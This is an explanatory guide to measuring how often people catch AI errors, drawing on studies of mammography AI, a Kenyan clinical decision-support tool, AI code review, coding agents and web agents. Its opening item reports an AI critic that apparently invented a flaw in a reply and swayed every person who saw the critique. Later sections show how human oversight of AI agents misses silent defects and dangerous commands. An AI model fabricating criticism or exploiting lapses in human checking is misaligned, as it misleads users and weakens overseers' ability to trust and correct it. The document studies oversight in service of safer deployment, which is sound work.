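In one item of the October study, the AI help may have invented a flaw. A user had asked about harmful effects of music and received two very similar replies, one of which ended with a question about a movie the user had watched. The user and all three people who judged without help preferred that reply. Sonnet's explanation described the movie question as out of place, and one of Gemini's filled-in answers called it an irrelevant or made-up reference. All six people who saw this help chose the other reply. Nobody in the study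 could check the criticism, because the item left out the earlier conversation, in which the user may well have mentioned a movie.

To measure a critic's effect, an office has to count separately the errors the critic finds, the errors it misses, the correct outputs it criticises and the correct outputs it leaves alone. Suppose the lender adds a critic to the batch of 10,000 figures in which the original clerk caught 300 of 500 errors.

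| | Figures | Clerk rejects without the critic | Clerk rejects with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the critic flags it | 400 | 250 | 360 |
| Wrong, and the critic misses it | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Right, but the critic invents a flaw | 950 | 67 | 380 |
| Right, and the critic leaves it alone | 8,550 | 598 | 430 |

The clerk's catch rate rises from 60% to 76%, and her false alarm rate from 7% to 8.5%. But she catches only 20 of the 100 errors the critic misses, compared with 50 before, because she now looks less carefully at unflagged figures. The number of errors they both miss therefore rises from 50 to 80. The lender could monitor this in ordinary work by running the critic on possible seeds in advance and planting some that it fails to flag.

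## Measure how often AI catches human errors

When the clerk at the lender types in figures and software checks them, the software's usefulness depends on two rates. The flag rate, which is the software's catch rate as a checker, is the share of her errors that it flags. The response rate is the share of those flags that lead her to respond correctly, here by entering the right figure.

Suppose she types 1,000 figures and gets 100 wrong. The software flags 90 of the errors, and she corrects 40% of those, or 36:

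correction rate = flag rate × response rate = 90% × 40% = 36%

The vendor could truthfully claim that its software finds nine in ten errors, but 64 of the 100 would still reach the loan desk.

False alarms make the result worse. If the software also flags 90 of the 900 correct figures, and the clerk changes one in ten of these to a wrong one, she adds 9 errors and the forms end up with 73 errors. If the clerk had made only 20 errors in 1,000 figures, the same software would increase the total, because she would correct about 7 errors and introduce about 10.

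The clerk might also have corrected some of the 36 errors without a warning, for example when she read through the finished form. To find out, the lender could run the software for all its clerks but hide the warnings from a random half of them. It could then compare how many of the flagged errors remain uncorrected in each group.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), because each may see cancers the other misses. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a routine with fewer human readings. According to Lund University, AI software scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas on her images. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026)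 compared this routine with standard double reading among 105,934 randomly assigned women. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
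| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the false alarm rate was 1.5%. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with the AI.

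The trial's main aim was to show that the new routine did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support may not have lowered the rate. The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031).

#### What interval cancers reveal

For each interval cancer in the AI-supported group, either the software and the radiologist both missed it, or the software marked it and a radiologist dismissed the mark. Researchers need to count interval cancers to estimate how many cancers screening misses, because doctors do not investigate women whose mammograms look normal.

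But interval cancers include only the missed cancers that are diagnosed before follow-up ends. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading, while the interval cancer rate fell by only 0.2. In total, doctors diagnosed 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 6.76 in the standard-reading group. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. If so, at least 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard-reading group were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended, and the two radiologists found at most 5.0 of every 7.95 cancers, or 63%, rather than the reported 73.8%.

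Some of those cancers might never have harmed anyone, in which case finding them does little good. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

Interval cancers can also make readers look worse than they are, because some tumours were not visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. If the same share applied to the roughly 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI-supported group, about 25 would have been visible on the original images. That may be an overestimate, because a tumour is easier to see when you know the woman developed one.

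AI software may pick up signs that people cannot see. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a commercial model gave about 45% of interval cancers its top score of 10, the score that sent an image to two radiologists in the MASAI trial. Interval cancers fell by only about 12% in that trial. The two results come from different studies, but one possible reason for the gap is that radiologists had little to act on when the score was high and the image looked normal. The model may also have reacted to a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. To rule that out, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists check whether the AI had located the cancer correctly in 429 interval cancers.

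MASAI compared two complete routines, so its detection rates do not separate the flag rate from the response rate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design that makes them easier to separate. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. Researchers can then count the cancers that only the AI flagged and how many of those cases were recalled for further tests after the meeting.

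### Warnings for clinicians in Nairobi

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the software flagged his fast heart rate and a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart. The flag helped only because she acted on it. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

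The software, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics. It sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians make every decision themselves. They can ignore a yellow warning but have to acknowledge a red one before they continue.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, it ran the tool in "shadow mode", which recorded the warnings without showing them. The table shows results from March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

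| Type of error | Fall in errors with the tool (95% interval) | Implied share of visits with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | from about 35% to 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | from about 57% to 49% |

The last column follows from the published number of visits needed to prevent one error, which was 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Graders judged that even with the tool, about half of all visits involved a treatment error.

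#### How clinicians responded over time

Penda measured how clinicians responded to the warnings by counting visits in which the software's final rating of any part of the notes was still red. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Clinicians in that group either didn't see the warnings or rarely acted on them. In one of those early visits, the software repeatedly advised oxygen for an infant who later died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings.

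Penda then made the software faster, had clinicians coach each other, and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. By the end of the study, 20% of visits with the tool ended with a red rating, compared with 40% without it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the response rate. Late in the study, about 35% of visits with the tool had a red warning when some part of the notes was first checked, and 20% ended with one. If every visit that ended in red also started in red, clinicians cleared about 43% of the warnings. In the other group, which wasn't shown the warnings, 45% to 50% of visits started in red and 40% ended in red, so clinicians cleared 11% to 20% of the warnings by completing their notes. Seeing the warnings therefore accounts for perhaps 23 to 32 of the 43 percentage points.

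A clinician can clear a warning by writing a fuller note, without correcting an error. Notes did grow longer in the group with the tool.

#### Who decided what was an error

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits on a five-point scale, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. The graders did not know that the study concerned an AI tool, so they could not favour either group. But when two of them graded the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. The fall in errors is therefore more trustworthy than the error rates, because inconsistent grading affected both groups.

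The graders saw only the clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two OpenAI models that graded the same kind of notes found larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest these falls may be larger because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

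The physicians' grades also give some idea of what the software failed to flag. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green result for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rates were similar, at 29% of red cases and 31% of green ones.

#### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the same tool, which provides more of the evidence on patients. The trial covered 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. A panel graded 2,000 sets of notes and again preferred those written with the tool. For example, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool.

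Clinicians' care of patients changed less. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, antimalarial prescribing or the diagnosis of high blood pressure, although some of the numbers were small. Treatment failed, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms, in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

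### Prescribing alerts and appropriate overrides

Hospitals have used simpler warnings for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another medicine. Doctors override a large share of these alerts, but many overrides are sensible. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already have arranged blood tests to watch for side effects. Two hospitals with the same override rate can therefore differ greatly in safety.

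| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on, of 120 alerts that deserved action | 80 | 20 |
| Acted on, of 880 alerts that did not | 20 | 80 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate overrides | 860 of 900 (96%) | 800 of 900 (89%) |
| Response rate | 67% | 17% |

Researchers grade whether each override was appropriate to tell these hospitals apart. But the share of appropriate overrides is also a weak measure, because it depends mostly on the quality of the alerts. A doctor who dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 88% of the time. The response rate distinguishes the hospitals much better, but calculating it requires grading the alerts doctors followed as well as those they overrode.

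Graders should judge each alert using only what the doctor could have known at the time, preferably without knowing what the doctor did or what happened to the patient.

Agweyu and colleagues had experts grade 1,000 of Penda's red warnings in a similar way. The experts rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The response rate is therefore about 20% or 77%, depending on whether partial compliance counts.

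The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed some or all of it. Evidently, the experts often thought partial compliance wasn't enough, so 77% is much too high. But a valid warning doesn't always mean the clinician has made a clinical error. For example, Penda set up the software to give a red warning when vital signs are missing from the notes, and a clinician who ignores that warning may still treat the patient correctly.

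### AI comments on code

Programmers usually have someone else review a change to a program before it takes effect, and AI tools now write many of the review comments. GitHub, a site where people develop software together, keeps public records of these comments. Two independent studies used these records to measure how programmers responded to AI comments, but they defined a response differently.

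Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, checked whether programmers changed their code as review comments suggested. They analysed 4,486 comments from four AI tools and 1,166 from people working on the same projects over the same periods. Between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments led to a change, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of the human ones. Tools that commented on a particular block of code prompted changes more often than those that commented on a whole file.

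Vagueness was part of the problem. About 40% of the most popular tool's comments contained no suggestion or only a very general one, such as advice to test thoroughly. But vagueness explains little of the gap between AI and people, because excluding such comments would raise the best tool's rate from 19% to 25% and the human rate from 60% to 75%.

A language model labelled each comment by whether it had led to changes. Its labels matched human judgements in about 91% of a test sample, so its errors are too few to explain the difference. The tools mostly ran on older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the low rates may not apply to current models.

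*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments from newer tools in 341 projects. People marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. These rates are far higher than those Sun and colleagues found, but a programmer can also mark a comment as resolved to get rid of it. Programmers can also accept a comment without marking it as resolved, as they had in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that the researchers read.

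It is also unclear which versions of the tools wrote the comments. The paper gives December 2023 as the cut-off date for the code changes it covers, but also reports that one of the AI agents in its search did not appear until December 2024.

#### How many comments were wrong

In the 470 discussions, programmers rejected 67 comments (14%) as incorrect. In another 112, they explained that they had written the code that way on purpose. Excluding the 114 accepted comments, 19% were incorrect.

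Those percentages can't be applied to AI comments in general, because the discussions came only from unresolved comments that programmers had answered. The code's author had answered just 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. Programmers may have ignored many wrong comments without explanation, and the about 39,000 resolved comments may include wrong ones that somebody dismissed or followed. Comments with a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, but a ready-made change makes both good and bad suggestions easier to adopt.

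#### The missing flag rate

About 11,100 of the resolved comments concerned possible defects, namely functions that were missing or didn't work properly. Neither study counted the defects that the tools missed, so neither can provide a flag rate.

A company could use its past code changes to estimate how often an AI reviewer catches human errors. It would collect changes that later turned out to contain bugs, run the reviewer on the original code without access to the later fixes, and count how many of the bugs it points out. Running the reviewer on changes that have worked well for years would give a false alarm rate. The estimate would leave out bugs that nobody has discovered.

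### When false alarms weaken the response

People who receive many false warnings have good reason to stop reading them. Penda found that clinicians may begin to ignore warnings when the threshold for showing them is too low. In its early tests, red warnings often appeared because a clinician had not recorded details of the patient's history that the clinics do not usually collect, so Penda made the software more lenient about these details. It also fixed a fault that made the software check unfinished notes each time a clinician acknowledged a warning, which could produce a series of pointless pop-ups.

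A less sensitive system can therefore lead to more corrected errors. Suppose the lender raises its software's threshold, so that it flags 70 of the clerk's 100 errors instead of 90, but only 9 correct figures instead of 90. The share of warnings that are justified rises from 50% to 89%. If her response rate rises from 40% to 60%, she corrects 42 errors instead of 36. The change increases the number of corrected errors as long as her response rate rises above about 51%.

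Whether it would rise that much is uncertain. Penda's clinicians responded better after the changes, but they also received coaching and a faster tool, so it is unclear how much the reduction in false alarms helped. The lender could test this by randomly giving some clerks the sensitive version and others the stricter one for several weeks. It should compare how the two groups respond to errors that both versions flag, and exclude the rest. Otherwise the clerks with the stricter version might seem more responsive only because their warnings concern more obvious errors.

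### Test whether people become less careful

A clerk who knows that software will check her figures may take less care over them. If she makes 130 errors instead of 100, and the flag and response rates stay at 90% and 40%, 83 errors remain instead of 64. She would have to make about 156 errors before 100 remained, the number she would leave without the software.

To detect such a change, an office has to save the work as it was before any warning appeared. Penda's records come close to this. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the notes gave a red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the warnings and avoided some mistakes before the tool could flag them. Early warnings about a patient's history could also explain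 part of the fall, by improving the diagnosis that followed, but they found the same fall in history-taking alone.

This is reassuring only about the kinds of error the software flags. Clinicians could have become more careful about those errors and less careful about others, much as the students in Skitka's flight task overlooked events when their computer aid didn't prompt them. To find out, physicians would have to grade the first versions of the notes in both groups and report separately on errors that the software tends to miss.

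An experiment could also separate the effect of expecting a check from the effect of learning from warnings. The lender would tell a random half of its clerks that software will check each form after they finish it, and tell the others that it will not. Warnings would appear only after a form was complete, and the lender would count the errors in that first version by comparing it with the borrowers' reports. On the first day, the two groups would differ only in what they expected. Over several weeks, the lender could see whether the clerks who expect a check become careless or learn to avoid mistakes.

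Withholding warnings is riskier in a clinic. During Penda's study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had raised several red warnings that the clinician could not see. A clinic that repeats the experiment could have a senior clinician watch the hidden warnings and step in when one looks urgent, then record those cases separately.

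## Judge a reported catch rate

An office that can't run its own experiment may want to borrow a catch rate from somebody else's. Published rates vary widely, though. In the emissions experiment people caught 82% of wrong digits, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Much of that gap may come from how the researchers set up the tests, and seven questions help to show what a published figure measures:

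- What counted as a catch: a flag, a rejection, or a right final answer?
- Who decided that an output was wrong, and from what evidence?
- What share of the outputs was wrong?
- Who did the checking, and how much time did they have?
- How well would the same people have done without the AI?
- How often did they reject outputs that were right?
- Did the AI make the errors itself, or did the researchers write them?

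The lender's clerk's 60% catch rate came with answers to most of these questions, but a reader still needs to know how long she had for each figure and how many of the 500 wrong figures she would have got right on her own.

### Radiologists with a fictitious AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images and guiding follow-up. The researchers chose a category for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

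| Experience | Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives correction rates. The catch rates may be higher, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category caught the error without correcting it.

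Subtracting the other column of percentages from 100% gives the false correction rate. Inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong category in 20.3% of the cases where the suggestion was right, so they rejected right suggestions at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. If the percentages hold for the 40 test images, of which 30% had a wrong suggestion, these readers were right on about 62% of the images, compared with the 70% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Even the very experienced readers would have scored about 71%, barely better than the fictitious system.

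In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these rates to real screening. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the rates, because frequent errors tend to make people more suspicious, but the ten right suggestions at the start may have made these readers more trusting.

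The 79.7% and 19.8% rates also come from different mammograms. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the 12 images with wrong suggestions correctly by themselves, the suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 60 percentage points, but if those images were difficult and they would have managed only 40%, the drop was about 20 points. The published comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between readers with and without help, so we can't tell from it how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy.

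### What readers can do without the AI

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers could therefore detect most of these cancers on their own, but they overlooked many of them when using prompts that did not mark them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

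Comparing readers' aided and unaided judgments can also show that the AI did not cause their errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable, the best answer on the scale.

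| Experience | Without the AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The very experienced readers failed to give the best answer in 11 of 30 readings with the AI, but they gave it no more often when they worked alone, so the results with the AI are not enough to show automation bias. The harmless features evidently looked suspicious even without the false marks. For inexperienced readers, 11 of the 23 imperfect ratings would probably have happened anyway, and the false marks account for about 12.

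Each cell has only 30 readings, so a few different answers would change these percentages noticeably. A slightly raised rating also might not have changed the patient's treatment.

### The same cases with right and wrong estimates

When an unaided group is impractical, researchers can at least give right and wrong advice on equally difficult cases. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, did this with 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). They wrote two versions of each of 15 breast-imaging cases, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points too high or too low. A random half of the residents saw each version.

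The residents read written descriptions, not images, then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan. Early-stage residents made the right recommendation in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The rates were nearly the same (90.7% and 89.3%) for residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology.

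Each case appeared with both kinds of estimate, so harder cases cannot explain the 32-point fall among the early-stage residents. But the fall includes any benefit from sensible estimates as well as the harm from wrong ones. For example, if those residents would have got 60% right without any estimate, sensible estimates added about 17 points and wrong ones took away about 15.

The reported catch rate also depends on which answer is scored. When the case described a cancer and the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS group in 4 of 25 answers (16%) but the right next step in 12 of 25 (48%). The next step probably matters more to a patient, but a wrong category in a written report could mislead the next doctor who reads it.

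Two radiologists specified the cases, had ChatGPT write them, and agreed on the right answers. The patients were fictional, so no biopsy could check those answers. The cases may therefore be more clear-cut than real ones, in which findings often conflict.

### Physicians and faulty advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

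Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. For the physicians' preferred diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The 73.3% and 76.1% averages are not catch rates, because both include the three cases where the advice was sound. If physicians in the faulty-advice group did as well on those three cases as the other group, they scored about 62% for the preferred diagnosis on the three cases with faulty advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The fall would then be about 29 points, twice the published difference.

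Even 62% would not be the share of errors physicians corrected, because the score includes partial credit. According to the copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, a preferred diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate one, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. Physicians could score 62% by finding the best diagnosis in 62% of cases and being wrong in the rest, or by finding it in 24% and giving a reasonable alternative in the other 76%.

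Some physicians also never read the faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. A physician who reached the right diagnosis without reading the advice did not catch an error. If those who did not consult it scored 90.5% on the faulty cases, those who did would have averaged about 49%. An employer whose software shows the advice to everyone should expect a score closer to 49%.

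The comparison group also had ChatGPT's help, so the trial did not measure how well physicians would have done by themselves. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians scored a median of 74% with ordinary reference sources and 76% with access to GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The two trials used different physicians, cases and graders, so the similarity between the 74% with ordinary sources and the 73.3% from Pakistan may be a coincidence, and it isn't enough to conclude that faulty advice merely cancels the benefit of the AI.

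All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. The errors still misled them, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. The effect may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

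### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

People who oversee an AI agent usually see finished work, not a suggestion for a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. All knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code had a visible failure: it failed an automatic check and came with a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, its code had a silent defect that the check did not detect.

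In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice the error, because the balance should have been zero. The instructions warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

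Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked how far each attempt got, which shows why the definition of a catch matters.

| What the participant did | Silent defects | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required check | 65 | 92% |
| Recognised the defect | 32 | 45% |
| Fixed it | 28 | 39% |

The 32 include two defects that participants fixed without a targeted test, so the catch rate is 45% and the repair rate 88%. In 23 cases people checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to review its own code. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in five more they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. An employer that recorded only whether staff had tested the code would report 92%.

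The visible failures could have changed the result just as much. Participants had to make the check pass before handing in their work, so these failures were hard to ignore. If participants fixed all 71, counting both kinds of error together would have given a correction rate of 70%.

The 39% is also an average across two halves of the study. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. One participant said an unexpected failure made him suspect a trap. The 28% is more relevant to an office whose staff never learn which errors they missed.

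Correction rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. They rose with programming skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. These percentages are uncertain because each person had at most two silent defects to correct, which gives at most 12 for the beginners and 14 for the advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

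Participants' confidence was a poor warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time seems to be a better sign, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But these times include fixing the code, so the difference does not show that slower checking finds more defects.

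The main analysis gives no false alarm rate, although the study included 72 tasks with correct code. If participants rewrote much of that code too, some of the 28 repairs may reflect a general willingness to make changes. Four of the six programs were wrong, which would encourage this. The researchers also wrote the defects themselves. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that he would have checked more carefully in serious work.

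### Employees checking a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used real errors made by an agent, Magentic-UI. It looks things up by operating a web browser and records its steps with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the last study, each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web to check it. For four answers they saw the agent's ordinary record, and for the other four they saw a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

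People judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new display. Readers can also use the published averages to calculate separately how well people judged right answers and wrong answers.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |

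The new display did not raise the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. With 24 wrong answers, a catch rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person judged several answers.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7 on average) than with the ordinary record (3.6). Some explained that the agent's plan, requirements and assumptions all seemed sensible, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

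The catch rate in this study doesn't measure whether people corrected errors, because they only had to say whether an answer was right. The first of the three studies shows that people can catch an error without correcting it. Twelve people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and guessed it. Three of those six people noticed, but nobody worked out the correct answer.

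That study also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as an error. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. An auditor comparing the list with the request would count a missed error, even though the participant knowingly accepted an incomplete answer. Participants also disagreed about how to calculate the aquarium's ticket prices, which changed from day to day.

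In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a text that linked to its sources, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. But each type of summary was tested on its own set of tasks, two of which had wrong answers, so differences in task difficulty could explain the range. For some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right response, so a person could be counted as correct without finding the error.

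### Differences between people and between designs

Differences between people are easiest to see when they judge the same material under the same conditions. The very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones corrected 20%. Allowing for the variation among readers, the 95% intervals are roughly 34% to 57% and 10% to 29%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but that doesn't mean they were equally skilled, because a weak reader who follows right advice gets the same result as an expert.

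The gap between early-stage and advanced residents also reflects differences between people, but some of it is unrelated to deference to AI. The advanced residents made better recommendations even when the estimate was sensible (91% versus 77%), so they probably knew more about the cases.

Comparisons across studies are much less informative about people. Advanced residents made the right recommendation in 89% of cases with a wrong estimate, while radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience corrected only 46% of wrong suggestions. But the residents read a description in which somebody had already picked out the findings, and the radiologists had to find them in an image. The difference in rates is therefore hardly evidence that trainees resist bad advice better than senior specialists.

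The task can also change what people are trying to do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people directly whether each answer was correct, while Anthropic's testers had other work to finish. Because of this difference, readers can't tell from the catch rates of 54% and 13.6% whether Anthropic's testers were less capable.

An average catch rate can hide large differences between groups. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that residents made the right recommendation in 67.3% of cases with wrong estimates, but that figure combines 45% for junior residents with 89% for the other group. A hospital staffed by junior doctors at night would overestimate its catch rate by 22 points if it used the average.

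An average across studies is worse, because it depends on which studies are included. The simple average of the eight rates for wrong outputs in the table below is about 48%, but it falls to 41% without the residents. Weighting the studies by size would make the average more stable, but it would still mix diagnoses, code defects and aquarium prices, and it would count partial credit as a caught error.

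An office should start from the study whose errors, checkers and working conditions are closest to its own, and treat that study's rate as a rough guess until it has planted some errors or audited some approvals. None of the rates in the table comes with a matching rate for people working without AI, so none shows how many errors the AI's output caused people to miss.

| Study | Checkers | Wrong outputs | What the rate measures | Rate when the AI was wrong | Wrong result when the AI was right |
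|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, invented | Right BI-RADS category | 20%, 25% and 46%, rising with experience | 20%, 19% and 18% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Half, invented | Right next step for the patient | 45% early-stage, 89% advanced | 23% early-stage, 9% advanced |
| Qazi's trial | 22 physicians with faulty advice | 3 of 6, invented | Score for preferred diagnosis, with partial credit | About 62%, estimated | Control group lost 9.5% of the points |
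| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks, invented | Silent defect fixed | 39% | No rate in the main analysis |
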